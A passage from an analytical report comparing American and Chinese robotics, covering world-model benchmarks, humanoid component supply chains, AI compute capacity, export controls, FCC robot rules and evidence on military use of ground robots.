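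World models helped much less when the robot had to handle objects. The best one raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, or about four more successes in 200 trials. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues think this is because contact and friction are much harder to predict than how a room looks from another angle.

Shang and colleagues found a similar gap on a simulated two-armed robot. They used 2,000 videos of 50 tasks for training and another 500 for testing. Their scores run from 0 to 1. The number in brackets in the table is each model's rank among all 14.

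| Model | Developer | Image quality | Accuracy of arm's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.6 | Alibaba | 0.68 (1) | 0.12 (11) |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5, text version | Nvidia | 0.67 (2) | 0.08 (13) |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | 0.66 (3) | 0.12 (10) |
| GigaWorld-0 | GigaAI | 0.50 (4) | 0.16 (8) |
| WoW | Beijing humanoid centre | 0.46 (5) | 0.21 (5) |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5, action version | Nvidia | 0.45 (6) | 0.29 (4) |
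| Ctrl-World | Stanford and Tsinghua researchers | 0.35 (10) | 0.48 (1) |
| IRASim | ByteDance | 0.35 (11) | 0.36 (2) |

The comparison puts the commercial video models at a disadvantage. Ctrl-World, IRASim and the action version of Cosmos receive the robot's movements as input, while Google's Veo gets only a written instruction. Shang and colleagues also trained the open models further on robot recordings, which they couldn't do with Veo 3.1 or Alibaba's Wan 2.6. With the same training, those two models might predict the arm's path much better. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Cosmos, where the version with the worse pictures predicts the path more than three times as accurately.

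Across the models, the combined video score correlated at 0.83 with people's judgements but only 0.36 with success at planning a robot's movements. The second figure means that video scores account for about 13% of the variation in planning success, and it is based on just six models. A country whose models lead on visual quality may be well placed to sell video tools, but that lead is very weak evidence of how good its robots are.

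### World models as a place to practise

*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained robot control models by trial and error inside seven world models, then tested the control models in a conventional simulator.

| Where the control model practised | Pressing a bell | Adjusting a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 44% | 55% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 67% | 63% |
| Ctrl-World | 70% | 71% |
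| WoVR | 75% | 67% |
| The conventional simulator itself | 87% | 79% |

WoVR comes from researchers in China. Ctrl-World is harder to assign to a country, because its authors include both Robot Era's founder, Chen Jianyu, and Chelsea Finn of Stanford. Jin and colleagues did each training run only once and report its best result, so gaps of a few points mean little. Practice in a world model still clearly helped, but less than practice in the simulator, so world models are most valuable where no good conventional simulator exists.

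Results on a physical robot were much worse. Jin and colleagues used six world models to generate training data or plan movements for a two-armed robot that had to pour water and wipe a table. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model, method and task, the robot never succeeded. The robot had only 10 to 20 attempts at each combination, and a robot that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of about one in four. None of the six models came from an American company.

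World models may be more reliable for testing control models. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* describes a system that runs control models inside a world model and has another AI model grade the resulting videos. For eight control models, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with those from RoboArena, the real-robot ranking. The system can therefore rank control models without real-robot trials, but its success rates may still be wrong. Shang and colleagues found that both world models they used for testing overestimated how often robots would succeed.

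### An American system: Cosmos 3

*Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's paper on its newest family of world models, describes a single network that handles text, images, video, sound and actions. The network can work as a world model, an inverse dynamics model or a world-action model, depending on what the user supplies and what it must generate. It generates text one piece at a time, but it predicts video and actions by starting with random noise and refining it over several steps.

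Cars, robot arms and human hands all move differently, so Nvidia converts their movements into a common form. If Tₜ₋₁ and Tₜ are the position and orientation of a gripper in two successive frames, the action between them is

ΔTₜ = Tₜ₋₁⁻¹ Tₜ

which is the movement that takes the gripper from the first pose to the second. The same formula can describe a car turning a corner or a person turning their head. The network can therefore train on all of them.

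Nvidia selected the training material from tens of billions of images and videos. To make a robot control model, it trained the smaller version, Cosmos 3 Nano, on a further 350 hours of recordings of one type of robot arm in 564 settings. The resulting model takes in three camera views, an instruction and the arm's current position. It predicts the next 32 positions of the arm's joints, or about two seconds of movement, and the matching video. Unlike V-JEPA 2, it doesn't compare several possible futures before it acts.

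Cosmos 3 Nano scored 39.7 in Nvidia's summary of robot control results, compared with 28.1 for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. It also ranked first on three public tests, including RoboArena, when Nvidia submitted it. Its advantage over π0.5 may not come from world modelling, because it is several times larger and was trained differently.

Jin and colleagues provide more direct evidence that predictions can help. When they gave a simulated robot the true future camera images while it adjusted a bottle, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 32% without the images and 33% with the images in the wrong order. An actual world model would help less, because its predictions would be imperfect.

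Cosmos 3 also has a Chinese component. Nvidia took the part that compresses video for the network from Alibaba's Wan 2.2.

### A Chinese system: WoW

WoW, from the state-backed humanoid centre in Beijing, takes a picture of a scene and a written instruction and generates a video of a robot carrying it out. A second AI model reviews each video and rewrites the instruction until the result looks physically plausible. An inverse dynamics model then works out the robot's movements so that a control model can learn from the video. The centre's original 2025 paper describes a 14-billion-parameter version trained on 2 million recordings of robot interactions.

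To measure how much these examples help, Shang and colleagues used WoW to generate 25 for each of two simulated tasks and trained π0.5 on them. Success at adjusting a bottle rose from 2% to 45%, and at pressing a bell from 5% to 71%. Training on real recordings from the simulator gave 77% on the bottle and 66% on the bell. With 100 attempts per task, WoW's five-point advantage on the bell could easily be chance, but its 32-point deficit on the bottle could not. The next best model on the bottle, Wan 2.2, reached 15%.

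The generated examples did not fully replace real data, because Shang and colleagues had first trained WoW on recordings from the same simulator, about 40 per task on average. Some of the gain may therefore come from WoW reproducing those recordings with small variations. When WoW planned the robot's movements itself, it succeeded only about 20% of the time on each task.

In June 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government announced in *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026) that the smallest WoW model, with 1.3 billion parameters, had temporarily taken first place in a WorldArena contest for generating training data. It also said that robots grasped and placed objects much better with WoW's data than with data from leading rival models, but it gave no success rates. Jin and colleagues didn't include WoW in their tests of generated data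 on a physical robot.

### Does China lead in world models?

China probably leads in the number of open world models and the quality of those that people can explore. Chang called the country one of the most active testing grounds for the technology, and the WBench entries support that. For robots, the evidence doesn't show that either country leads. Chinese models did best at generating training data, but Shang and colleagues' published results for that test include no model from an American company. Nvidia reports that, in its own comparison, Cosmos 3 predicted the results of a robot's movements better than Ctrl-World did (26.0 against 23.0).

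Tran's description of China's lead as state-backed has less support than the rest of her claim. Private companies built all seven Chinese models at the top of WBench. The models from the state institutions Shanghai AI Laboratory, Nankai University and Tsinghua University came 14th, 15th and last. The private companies may still benefit from cheap computing or public contracts. WoW is the best example of a state-backed world model that outperformed its rivals, and it did so in a simulator.

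Many important models are missing from these rankings. Huawei, XPeng and their American competitors in self-driving cars have little reason to submit the models they train on private driving data. Google may have an unreleased model that is better than Genie 3, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. V-JEPA 2 doesn't generate images, so it can't be ranked in a video contest. The approach that Meta and LeCun favour is therefore almost absent from the public scores, and the current rankings wouldn't show whether it is the best one for robots.

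A fair test would further train both countries' newest models on the same robot recordings with the same computing time, then measure how much each improves the same control model on physical robots. It would need hundreds of attempts per task. Jin and colleagues have built most of the method, but they would have to add Cosmos 3 and WoW to their physical tests and run many more trials.

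## Dependence on foreign components and chips

Chinese and American developers build on each other's AI models, and the hardware in humanoid robots is even more international. Chinese makers buy their most precise mechanical parts from Japan and Europe, and many of their onboard computers from Nvidia. American makers need Chinese magnets, and Tesla reportedly buys Chinese actuators, the robot's motorised joints.

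### What is inside a humanoid

The parts for one humanoid typically cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. The table shows McKinsey's cost share for each part and the countries that lead in supplying it.

| Part | What it does | Share of parts cost | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Move the joints | 40–60% | China, for assembled modules |
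| Magnets | Make motors strong for their size | Within actuators | China |
| Reducers | Slow the motor and increase its force | Within actuators | Japan, then China |
| Screws | Turn rotation into a straight push | Within actuators | Germany and Japan |
| Sensors | Measure surroundings, force and touch | 10–20% | China for lidar, United States for force and touch |
| Hands | Grip and handle objects | Mostly within actuators and sensors | Switzerland, Germany and United States for the small motors |
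| Onboard computer and controls | Run the models and coordinate the joints | 10–15% | United States |
| Battery | Powers the robot | 5–10% | China, South Korea and Japan |

The frame accounts for another 5–10%, and wiring, cooling and other items make up the rest. The shares vary with the design. RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) puts actuators at over 30% of the cost of a high-end humanoid and more than 50% for some basic ones. The share is lower in high-end models because good hands, sensors and chips add to the total cost.

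In a rotary actuator, an electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a compact gearbox called a reducer lowers the speed and increases the force. If a motor turns 3,000 times a minute, a 100-to-1 reducer slows the joint to 30 turns a minute and gives it 100 times the motor's turning force, minus losses to friction. An encoder measures the joint's angle. In a linear actuator, a screw converts the motor's rotation into a straight push. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its newest pair of hands.

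### Who makes the parts

China has about 90% of the world's capacity for the permanent magnets inside motors, while Japan and the United States have 3% each, according to McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*. Magnets are the most concentrated part in the comparison. China has 40% of capacity for precision bearings and for encoders, and 30% for the boards that drive the motors.

Robot fingers need light motors with very little vibration, called coreless motors. Maxon of Switzerland, Faulhaber of Germany and Portescap of the United States together hold more than 70% of the market for these motors, according to *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung, 2025), a supply chain study for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank.

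A humanoid usually contains 20 to 30 reducers. Arms and necks use small, smooth harmonic reducers, while hips and legs often use sturdier rotary vector (RV) reducers. Two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, dominate these markets, but estimates of their shares differ widely. Cheung cites figures for 2023 that give Harmonic Drive Systems 85% of the world market and its Chinese rival Leaderdrive 15%. Those figures can't both be right, because they leave nothing for the smaller Chinese makers he also mentions. Humanoid.guide (2026), which sells a report on the supply chain, gives Harmonic Drive Systems 50% and China 42%. China has clearly gained market share, though the exact figures are doubtful.

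A part made in China may still depend on foreign equipment. The chief scientist of Chietom, a Beijing reducer maker, told Chinese media that over 80% of RV reducers are made in China. But China imports about 90% of the equipment used to make them, mostly from Japan. If Japan stopped selling the machines, existing factories could keep running for a while, but opening new ones would be much harder.

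Screws are China's clearest mechanical weakness. MERICS reports that Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan provide 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. Cheung also gives a figure of 90%, but as the three companies' share of China's high-end market. Both cite articles on the Chinese site Sina, and neither explains how the share was measured. The safest reading is that Chinese buyers of high-precision screws depend on these companies, not that the companies make 90% of the world's supply. Cheung adds that four out of five planetary roller screws sold in China in 2023 were imported. These screws use threaded rollers instead of balls, so they can carry heavier loads.

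China imports about 70% of its precision actuators and 90% of its ball screws, according to a US-China Economic and Security Review Commission finding reported in The Body Problem's *Sinew*. Humanoid.guide puts China's share of actuator module assembly at 55%. Both findings could be right if China assembles many ordinary actuators but imports the most precise ones.

Dependence on foreign parts can shrink quickly, as it has for sensors. *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cheung, 2025), given in February, listed torque sensors among the parts for which China relied on foreign suppliers. By October, Cheung was reporting that one Chinese company, Link-touch, had supplied more than 70% of the six-axis force sensors for China's humanoids in 2024. These sensors measure force and twist in three directions, which helps a robot handle delicate objects.

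Link-touch's more recent figures are less convincing. It reportedly shipped 70,000 of the sensors in the first half of 2025, more than five for every humanoid China built in the whole year, by MERICS's count. Unless the figure is wrong, many of the sensors must have gone into other machines or into storage.

### The head start from electric cars

Electric cars and humanoids both use batteries, motors, sensors and the electronics that control the motors. Cars with automated driving also share AI processors with humanoids. *Embodied Intelligence* (Cheung, 2025) describes how Chinese carmakers reuse this technology. XPeng's Iron humanoid uses the driving system from the company's cars for vision. GAC adapted force control software from its cars for its GoMate robot, and this reportedly put its work on force control nine months ahead of the industry average.

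The main advantage is volume. If a production line for robot motors costs $10 million and makes enough for 5,000 robots, the line alone adds $2,000 to the cost of each robot. A supplier that already makes millions of car motors can adapt an existing line and buy its copper and magnets in bulk. BYD reportedly makes 80% of its core robot components itself, which cuts their cost by 30–40%, though Cheung's sources for this are posts on Weibo and QQ.

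The parts used in cars and humanoid robots overlap only partly. A robot's wrist has no room for the large motors that fit in a car. TrendForce's *Development of China’s Humanoid Robot Industry* (2026) describes shrinking parts for humanoids as much harder than making them to automotive standards. McKinsey finds almost no overlap with cars in force and touch sensing. The car industry therefore helps most with batteries, cameras and ordinary motors, which were already the easiest parts to buy.

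### Counting companies and grading countries

MERICS also reports that China controls 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components. The figure comes from *The Humanoid 100*, a list Morgan Stanley analysts published in February 2025. It counts companies, but ciw.news' *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* presents it as a share of the whole chain.

China's share of companies can differ greatly from its share of sales. If ten Chinese companies each sell $10 million of reducers and one Japanese company sells $300 million, China has 91% of the companies but 25% of the sales. The count also depends on which companies the analysts considered important. ciw.news puts China's share of the "body" hardware at only 45%, which is hard to reconcile with 63% overall because the rest of the list would have to be more than 63% Chinese. That is unlikely if the rest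 includes the makers of AI chips and software.

A Chinese ranking from ZY&YR Innovation Hub gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C for motors, reducers, screws, sensors and other key components. MERICS reports the grades without explaining the criteria, and a single grade hides the difference between China's harmonic reducers and its special screws. Still, a Chinese source has little reason to grade Japan above China unless its analysts believe Japan is ahead. Six Degrees of Robotics' *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy* also reports that 35–45% of China's high-value robot components come from Japan.

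The same ranking puts American companies ahead of Chinese companies, with an A, for computing, data processing and communication modules and for assembled modules such as robot hands. The C for components is therefore a poor summary of American robot hardware as a whole.

### Nvidia in Chinese robots

Nvidia designed the Jetson Thor computer module to run AI models inside a robot. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive it, according to MERICS. It cost about 25,000 yuan at its launch in August 2025, roughly a twelfth the price of the cheapest industrial humanoids.

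Chinese developers also use Nvidia's software to develop their robots. Galbot created a dataset of simulated hand grasps in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's physics simulator. Unitree teaches its robots complex movements in Isaac Lab, which is built for learning by trial and error. Alibaba's cloud business trains models with GR00T, Nvidia's robot control model. According to Cheung, six of the 14 leading robotics companies that Nvidia named as users of its Cosmos platform in January 2025 were Chinese. He points out that these tools save Chinese companies from building their own infrastructure, so the dependence has also sped up their progress.

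Replacing the chip may be easier than replacing the hardware and software around it. McKinsey doesn't expect a shortage of onboard computers, but nobody sells a standard, safety-certified controller for humanoids. Each maker therefore has to connect an AI board to separate joint controllers and write the software that links them. A company that switches to a Chinese chip has to redo and retest part of that work.

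Simpler robots may already be able to do without American parts. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes Unitree's G1 as "entirely decoupled from American components". This doesn't necessarily conflict with Unitree's use of Jetson Thor and Isaac Lab. A walking controller is small enough to run on almost any modern processor. A typical VLA has seven billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the chip has to process them quickly enough for the robot to react. The G1's ability to walk and dance on Chinese parts is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese chip could replace Jetson Thor in a robot that runs a large control model.

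Driving processors are a likely source of substitutes, since Chinese carmakers already adapt them for robots, as Tesla has done with its car computer. Chinese world models could generate some of the training data that Cosmos now provides. A substitute for Isaac matters more, because control models still learn better in conventional simulators like Isaac than in world models.

### The chips that train world models

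Training a large world model takes many chips that constantly exchange data. Jetson modules are unsuitable because they can't connect to other chips and their relatively low memory bandwidth limits how fast they can read and write data. A Chinese company could therefore have all the edge chips it wants and still lack the computing capacity to train its models.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computers in its four buildings could use 286 megawatts of power. The estimate is based on how much heat the cooling units identified in satellite images could remove. Signs including water vapour and moving fans indicated that three of the buildings were operating.

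Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to infer that the three working buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, so the site was equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s corresponds to a share of 3% to 12%.

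The comparison also changes quickly. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowered Horinger's share to 5.5%. Cottier and Bye expected Horinger's fourth building to open by December, which would bring the share back to about 7%.

Horinger shows how Huawei's chips perform in a real data center, but it had used only 11% of all the 910C chips sold, so it can't show how many such sites China has. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a far larger, 1-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it. If the full gigawatt went to chips like Horinger's, the site would have very roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of Colossus 2's total.

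Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by March 2026. Even if every 910B were as fast as a 910C, these chips would together have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, less than Colossus 2 alone. China also has Nvidia chips and chips from other Chinese makers, so the national gap is smaller than this comparison suggests. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts US AI computing capacity at about nine times China's, and the China analyst Dan Wang puts it at about seven times in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

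The ratio is much smaller when measured by electricity capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data centres in the United States and over 24 in China. But those totals include data centres used for ordinary computing, and Chinese AI chips do less work per watt. Published estimates of China's capacity also differ by a factor of 15.

The shortage may not matter much for today's robot models. Zhang Jianzhong of Moore Threads expects the next breakthroughs to need tens of thousands of processors, which would still fit inside Horinger. Chinese companies also top the public ranking of explorable world models despite having less computing capacity. The shortage matters more if the best robot controllers remain general-purpose language models, because Chinese robot developers would then depend on the same scarce chips as every other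 AI company in the country.

### American dependence on Chinese parts

American humanoid makers differ greatly in how they buy actuators. The Body Problem infers Tesla's suppliers from news reports, analysts' notes and Thai investment approvals. Sanhua reportedly supplies linear actuators, Tuopu rotary joints, Leaderdrive harmonic reducers and Xinjian roller screws. Tesla has not confirmed a widely reported $685 million order with Sanhua. Sanhua and Tuopu in turn depend on Japan and Europe for many precision parts.

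Figure designs its own actuators, motors, sensors and batteries, and assembles the core technology in California. Boston Dynamics is developing actuators with Hyundai Mobis, a South Korean car parts maker. Both have avoided Tesla's reliance on Chinese actuator suppliers, but their motors still need magnets. A magnet can pass through several factories in other countries before it reaches an American robot, so a company may not know how much it depends on China.

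McKinsey reports that China does 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and has 90% of the capacity for processing and refining magnets. Elon Musk has said that problems with magnet supply affected Optimus production.

Trade statistics barely show this dependence because they count a finished German robot as a German import even if its motors contain Chinese magnets. China accounts for only 4.2% of American robotics imports, according to a manufacturers' association cited in The Body Problem, while almost 65% come from Japan, Germany and South Korea.

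In the best-known estimate of this dependence, the parts for Tesla's second-generation Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, according to RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026). *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026), an investor newsletter, attributes almost identical figures to Morgan Stanley, so several publications have probably repeated a single estimate.

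If the $131,000 estimate is right, the non-Chinese parts alone would cost more than the $100,000 break-even price for a robot that replaces an American worker. The same robot could be profitable with Chinese parts. But the estimate probably reflects today's tiny orders. McKinsey notes that suppliers have little reason to build dedicated production lines while demand is so low, and larger orders would bring the price down. The estimate may also understate the difficulty of avoiding Chinese parts if it counts a European motor with Chinese magnets as non-Chinese.

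### Which dependencies could end quickly

A country can end its dependence on a foreign part by making the part itself or by buying it from another supplier. The United States has an advantage in finding other suppliers, because its allies Japan, Germany and South Korea already make most of the mechanical parts. Harmonic Drive has a factory in Massachusetts. American companies could probably replace Chinese actuators within a few years if they accepted higher prices. McKinsey describes a car parts supplier that entered the humanoid business and became an important actuator supplier in under two years. Batteries would be easier to replace, because South Korean and Japanese companies already make the cells in large quantities.

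Magnets would take much longer. Capacity outside China could supply enough magnets for American humanoids, which need very few compared with cars, but robot makers would have to outbid carmakers and other large buyers. If humanoid production reached the millions that some companies hope for, the industry would need new mines, refineries and magnet factories, and redesigning the robots' actuators wouldn't make those faster to build.

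China is close to replacing foreign harmonic reducers and six-axis force sensors, at least for ordinary humanoids. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) reports that China is targeting movement and power parts first. China could soon replace foreign edge chips in simple robots too, but robots that run large control models may need Nvidia's modules for longer. Special screws and the machines that make RV reducers will be harder to replace. Chinese engineers can copy a screw's shape, but they also need grinding machines, measuring equipment and years of experience to make thousands that wear at the same rate.

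China will probably depend on foreign data-centre chips for longer than on any other foreign component. Huawei is on course to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The current bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Chinese production of this memory to grow rapidly by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times to nine times over the same period. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip to use this method won't arrive until 2030.

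## Export controls and other policies: what they could change

The United States and China both use trade law to exploit the other's dependence or reduce their own. Washington limits sales of data-centre chips to China, but these rules mostly do not cover the processors inside robots. Since July 2026, it has also barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from its market. Beijing requires licences to export some rare earths and magnets, and in October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies.

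### American rules on chips

The first US controls on advanced AI chips for China took effect on 7 October 2022, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) notes. They applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the connection test and began to use total processing performance (TPP):

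TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Exporters need a licence to sell China a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Some less powerful chips need a licence too, but only if their makers design or market them for data centres.

Jetson Thor, the Nvidia module in many advanced Chinese humanoids, performs about 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,140. (Nvidia advertises twice that speed by including gains from skipping zeros, which don't count towards TPP.) Because the module's TPP is about 14% below the limit and it isn't a data-centre product, Chinese robot makers can generally buy it without a licence.

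The department relaxed its policy on data-centre chips in January 2026. It began to decide case by case whether chips with a TPP below 21,000 could be sold to China, instead of refusing by default. Nvidia's H200 is below that limit, but its newer Blackwell data-centre chips are not.

Companies on the department's Entity List need a licence for most American technology, whatever its speed. In September 2025 the department applied the same rule to firms at least half owned by companies on the list, then suspended that change for a year as part of a truce with China. PRIA's *Robots Invading?*, a page on a regulation-tracking site, includes a later notice that prolongs the suspension. A robot maker that is not on the list can therefore still buy Jetson modules, even if its parent company is on it.

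### American rules on robots

Almost every device that emits radio signals needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. The FCC refuses authorisation to anything on its Covered List of security risks. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*, 2026).

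*FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (Allen, Egan and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, explains which robots the rule covers. They must move over the ground, operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), and have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls them. This includes humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots and most robot vacuums, but not fixed industrial robots, drones, medical robots or certain connected vehicles. A humanoid with no network connection would not be covered, but its maker couldn't update it remotely or collect data from it.

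The rule depends on where a robot is made, not on who owns the company that makes it. To count as domestic, a robot must come from an American factory, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost. Actuators account for 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so a maker that imports all its actuators fails the test even if everything else is American. But the FCC took the test from procurement law, which generally classifies a component based on where it is assembled, regardless of where its parts come from. An actuator assembled in Ohio with a Chinese magnet could count as American, so the rule does little to keep out Chinese magnets.

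The rule applies only to new models, although press reports often describe it as an import ban. Shops can keep importing and selling robots that the FCC has already authorised, including Unitree's G1, as long as the hardware stays the same. Makers of new foreign models can ask the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) for an exemption. They must disclose their owners, suppliers and software, and present a plan to move production to the United States. The department had granted no exemptions for robots when Allen and colleagues wrote in August. In October the FCC granted its first waiver allowing hardware changes to an authorised robot, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The waiver went to Intel, for foreign-made factory robots (TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*).

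The Covered List includes Huawei, Hikvision and several other Chinese companies, but the July version includes no humanoid maker. In December 2025 a group of lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add Unitree to its separate list of companies it considers linked to China's military. That list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts, so adding Unitree wouldn't stop an American university from buying its G1 robot.

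The FCC rule also leaves federal agencies free to buy foreign robots. The American Security Robotics Act, a 2026 bill, would bar them from buying ground robots, including humanoids, from companies tied to China or other adversaries. Another 2026 bill, the National Commission on Robotics Act, would set up a commission to recommend a national strategy.

Tariffs are the other possible restriction. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery on 2 September 2025. On 28 October 2026, President Trump accepted that the imports "threaten to impair the national security", but ordered talks with trading partners instead of imposing tariffs (White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components*, 2026). The 180-day window for talks ends on 26 April 2027, according to Sun's *Who Builds the Machines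 That Build the Machines?* (2026).

*US Finds Imported Robots a Security Threat*, from the Taiwanese site yam News (2026), reports that this was the third time in about three months that Trump had chosen talks over tariffs after such an investigation. On 13 August, however, he signed a proclamation imposing tariffs on drones, according to another Wiley alert, *Trump Administration Imposes Section 232 Tariffs on Drones and Their Parts* (2026). A general tariff on robots would hit allies hardest, because Japan, Germany and South Korea supply nearly two-thirds of American robot imports and China about 4%.

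### Chinese controls on magnets and AI

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets stay strong when a motor gets hot. Applicants have to explain how the buyer will use the material. That month Musk said China wanted assurances that the magnets for Tesla's Optimus humanoids wouldn't be used for military purposes. A licence system can therefore delay a particular company's robots without stopping all exports.

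China announced much broader rules in October 2025, covering more elements and some foreign products made with Chinese material. It suspended them for a year under the same truce that led Washington to suspend its rule on subsidiaries. The suspension didn't cover the April licences. Washington has extended its suspension, so China has probably extended its own.

The draft of 16 October 2026 covers technology, meaning designs and know-how, more than goods. It would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue. Companies could not export 14 of them at all and would need a licence for the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems.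 The draft also mentions designs for AI chips with stacked circuits. Yicai Global described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

None of the entries described in these accounts mentions robots or world models, but some could still apply to them. A world model trained on sensitive data from state-owned factories might fall under the ban on large models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models a company deploys overseas, but not models that foreign customers use over the internet. A humanoid usually carries its control model on board, so exporting the robot could count as deploying the model. The maker would then need a licence if the model contained restricted technology.

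The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Foreign developers could therefore keep using Chinese models such as Spirit v1.6, LingBot-World and Wan 2.2, though the final list might discourage companies from releasing successors. Even before the list is final, companies have to register exports of the technologies in advance under a separate rule that took effect on the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

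### Evidence of military use

*Embodied AI: How the US Can Beat China to the Next Tech Frontier* (2025), published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest security case. It claims that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is integrating humanoid robots into its fighting forces. Almost all its evidence on humanoids is articles and research papers. Wang Yonghua, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, argued that humanoids are better than other unmanned systems at replacing people in complex tasks. Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology noted that battles increasingly take place in cities, among buildings designed for people. In PLA Daily, Zhang Yicheng wrote that humanoids could draw fire away from soldiers. Another analyst saw casualties from street fighting in Taiwan as the biggest obstacle to taking the island.

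These texts show what some Chinese military thinkers want, but armies publish speculative articles about most new technologies. Hudson also cites researchers at the China Association for Science and Technology, a civilian body, who wrote in 2023 that a single humanoid's power in an attack would be "very limited", though large groups might achieve more. No army has such groups, and the humanoids on sale in 2026 have trouble inserting small parts even in a well-lit factory.

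The evidence on four-legged robots is much stronger. At Golden Dragon 2024, a joint exercise with Cambodia, Chinese troops displayed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back. Hudson reports similar systems in exercises with Laos, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam in 2023. Reuters reported in 2025 on a PLA tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, though it couldn't establish whether anyone had filled the order. Together these reports show that the PLA has tested armed ground robots and tried to buy more, but not how many it has or whether the robots can choose targets or cope with rough ground under fire.

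Chinese police already use robots regularly in public, though for work far from combat. Humanoids help direct rush-hour traffic in Mianyang, and a spherical robot that can carry a net gun has joined patrols in Hangzhou and Wenzhou. Hudson also contrasts a dancing Boston Dynamics robot with Unitree's boxing match and calls the difference "revelatory". The comparison is weak, since Chinese humanoids often dance and boxing is entertainment too.

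American forces have also tested rifle-armed robot dogs, and the proclamation on robot imports describes humanoids and four-legged robots as directly supporting the US military. Military interest therefore doesn't distinguish China from the United States. The stronger argument is that if ground robots became as important in war as small drones have in Ukraine, a country that could build tens of thousands a year would have an advantage, even if each robot were mediocre. That argument depends on factories and parts, and the factories that make robot dogs may matter more than those that make humanoids.

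### Data risks from connected robots

The security assessment behind the FCC rule warns that foreign governments could "remotely commandeer" robots or use them to watch Americans. The best evidence for this warning involves machines that are cheaper than humanoids. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the assessment cites a case in which someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000.

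The number matches a flaw, made public in early 2026, in robot vacuums from the Chinese company DJI. A hobbyist discovered it while trying to steer his own vacuum with a game controller, and he could reach machines in about two dozen countries. If the assessment refers to this case, it shows careless security, not a hostile act by China. The danger is still real, because a spy could exploit the same mistake.

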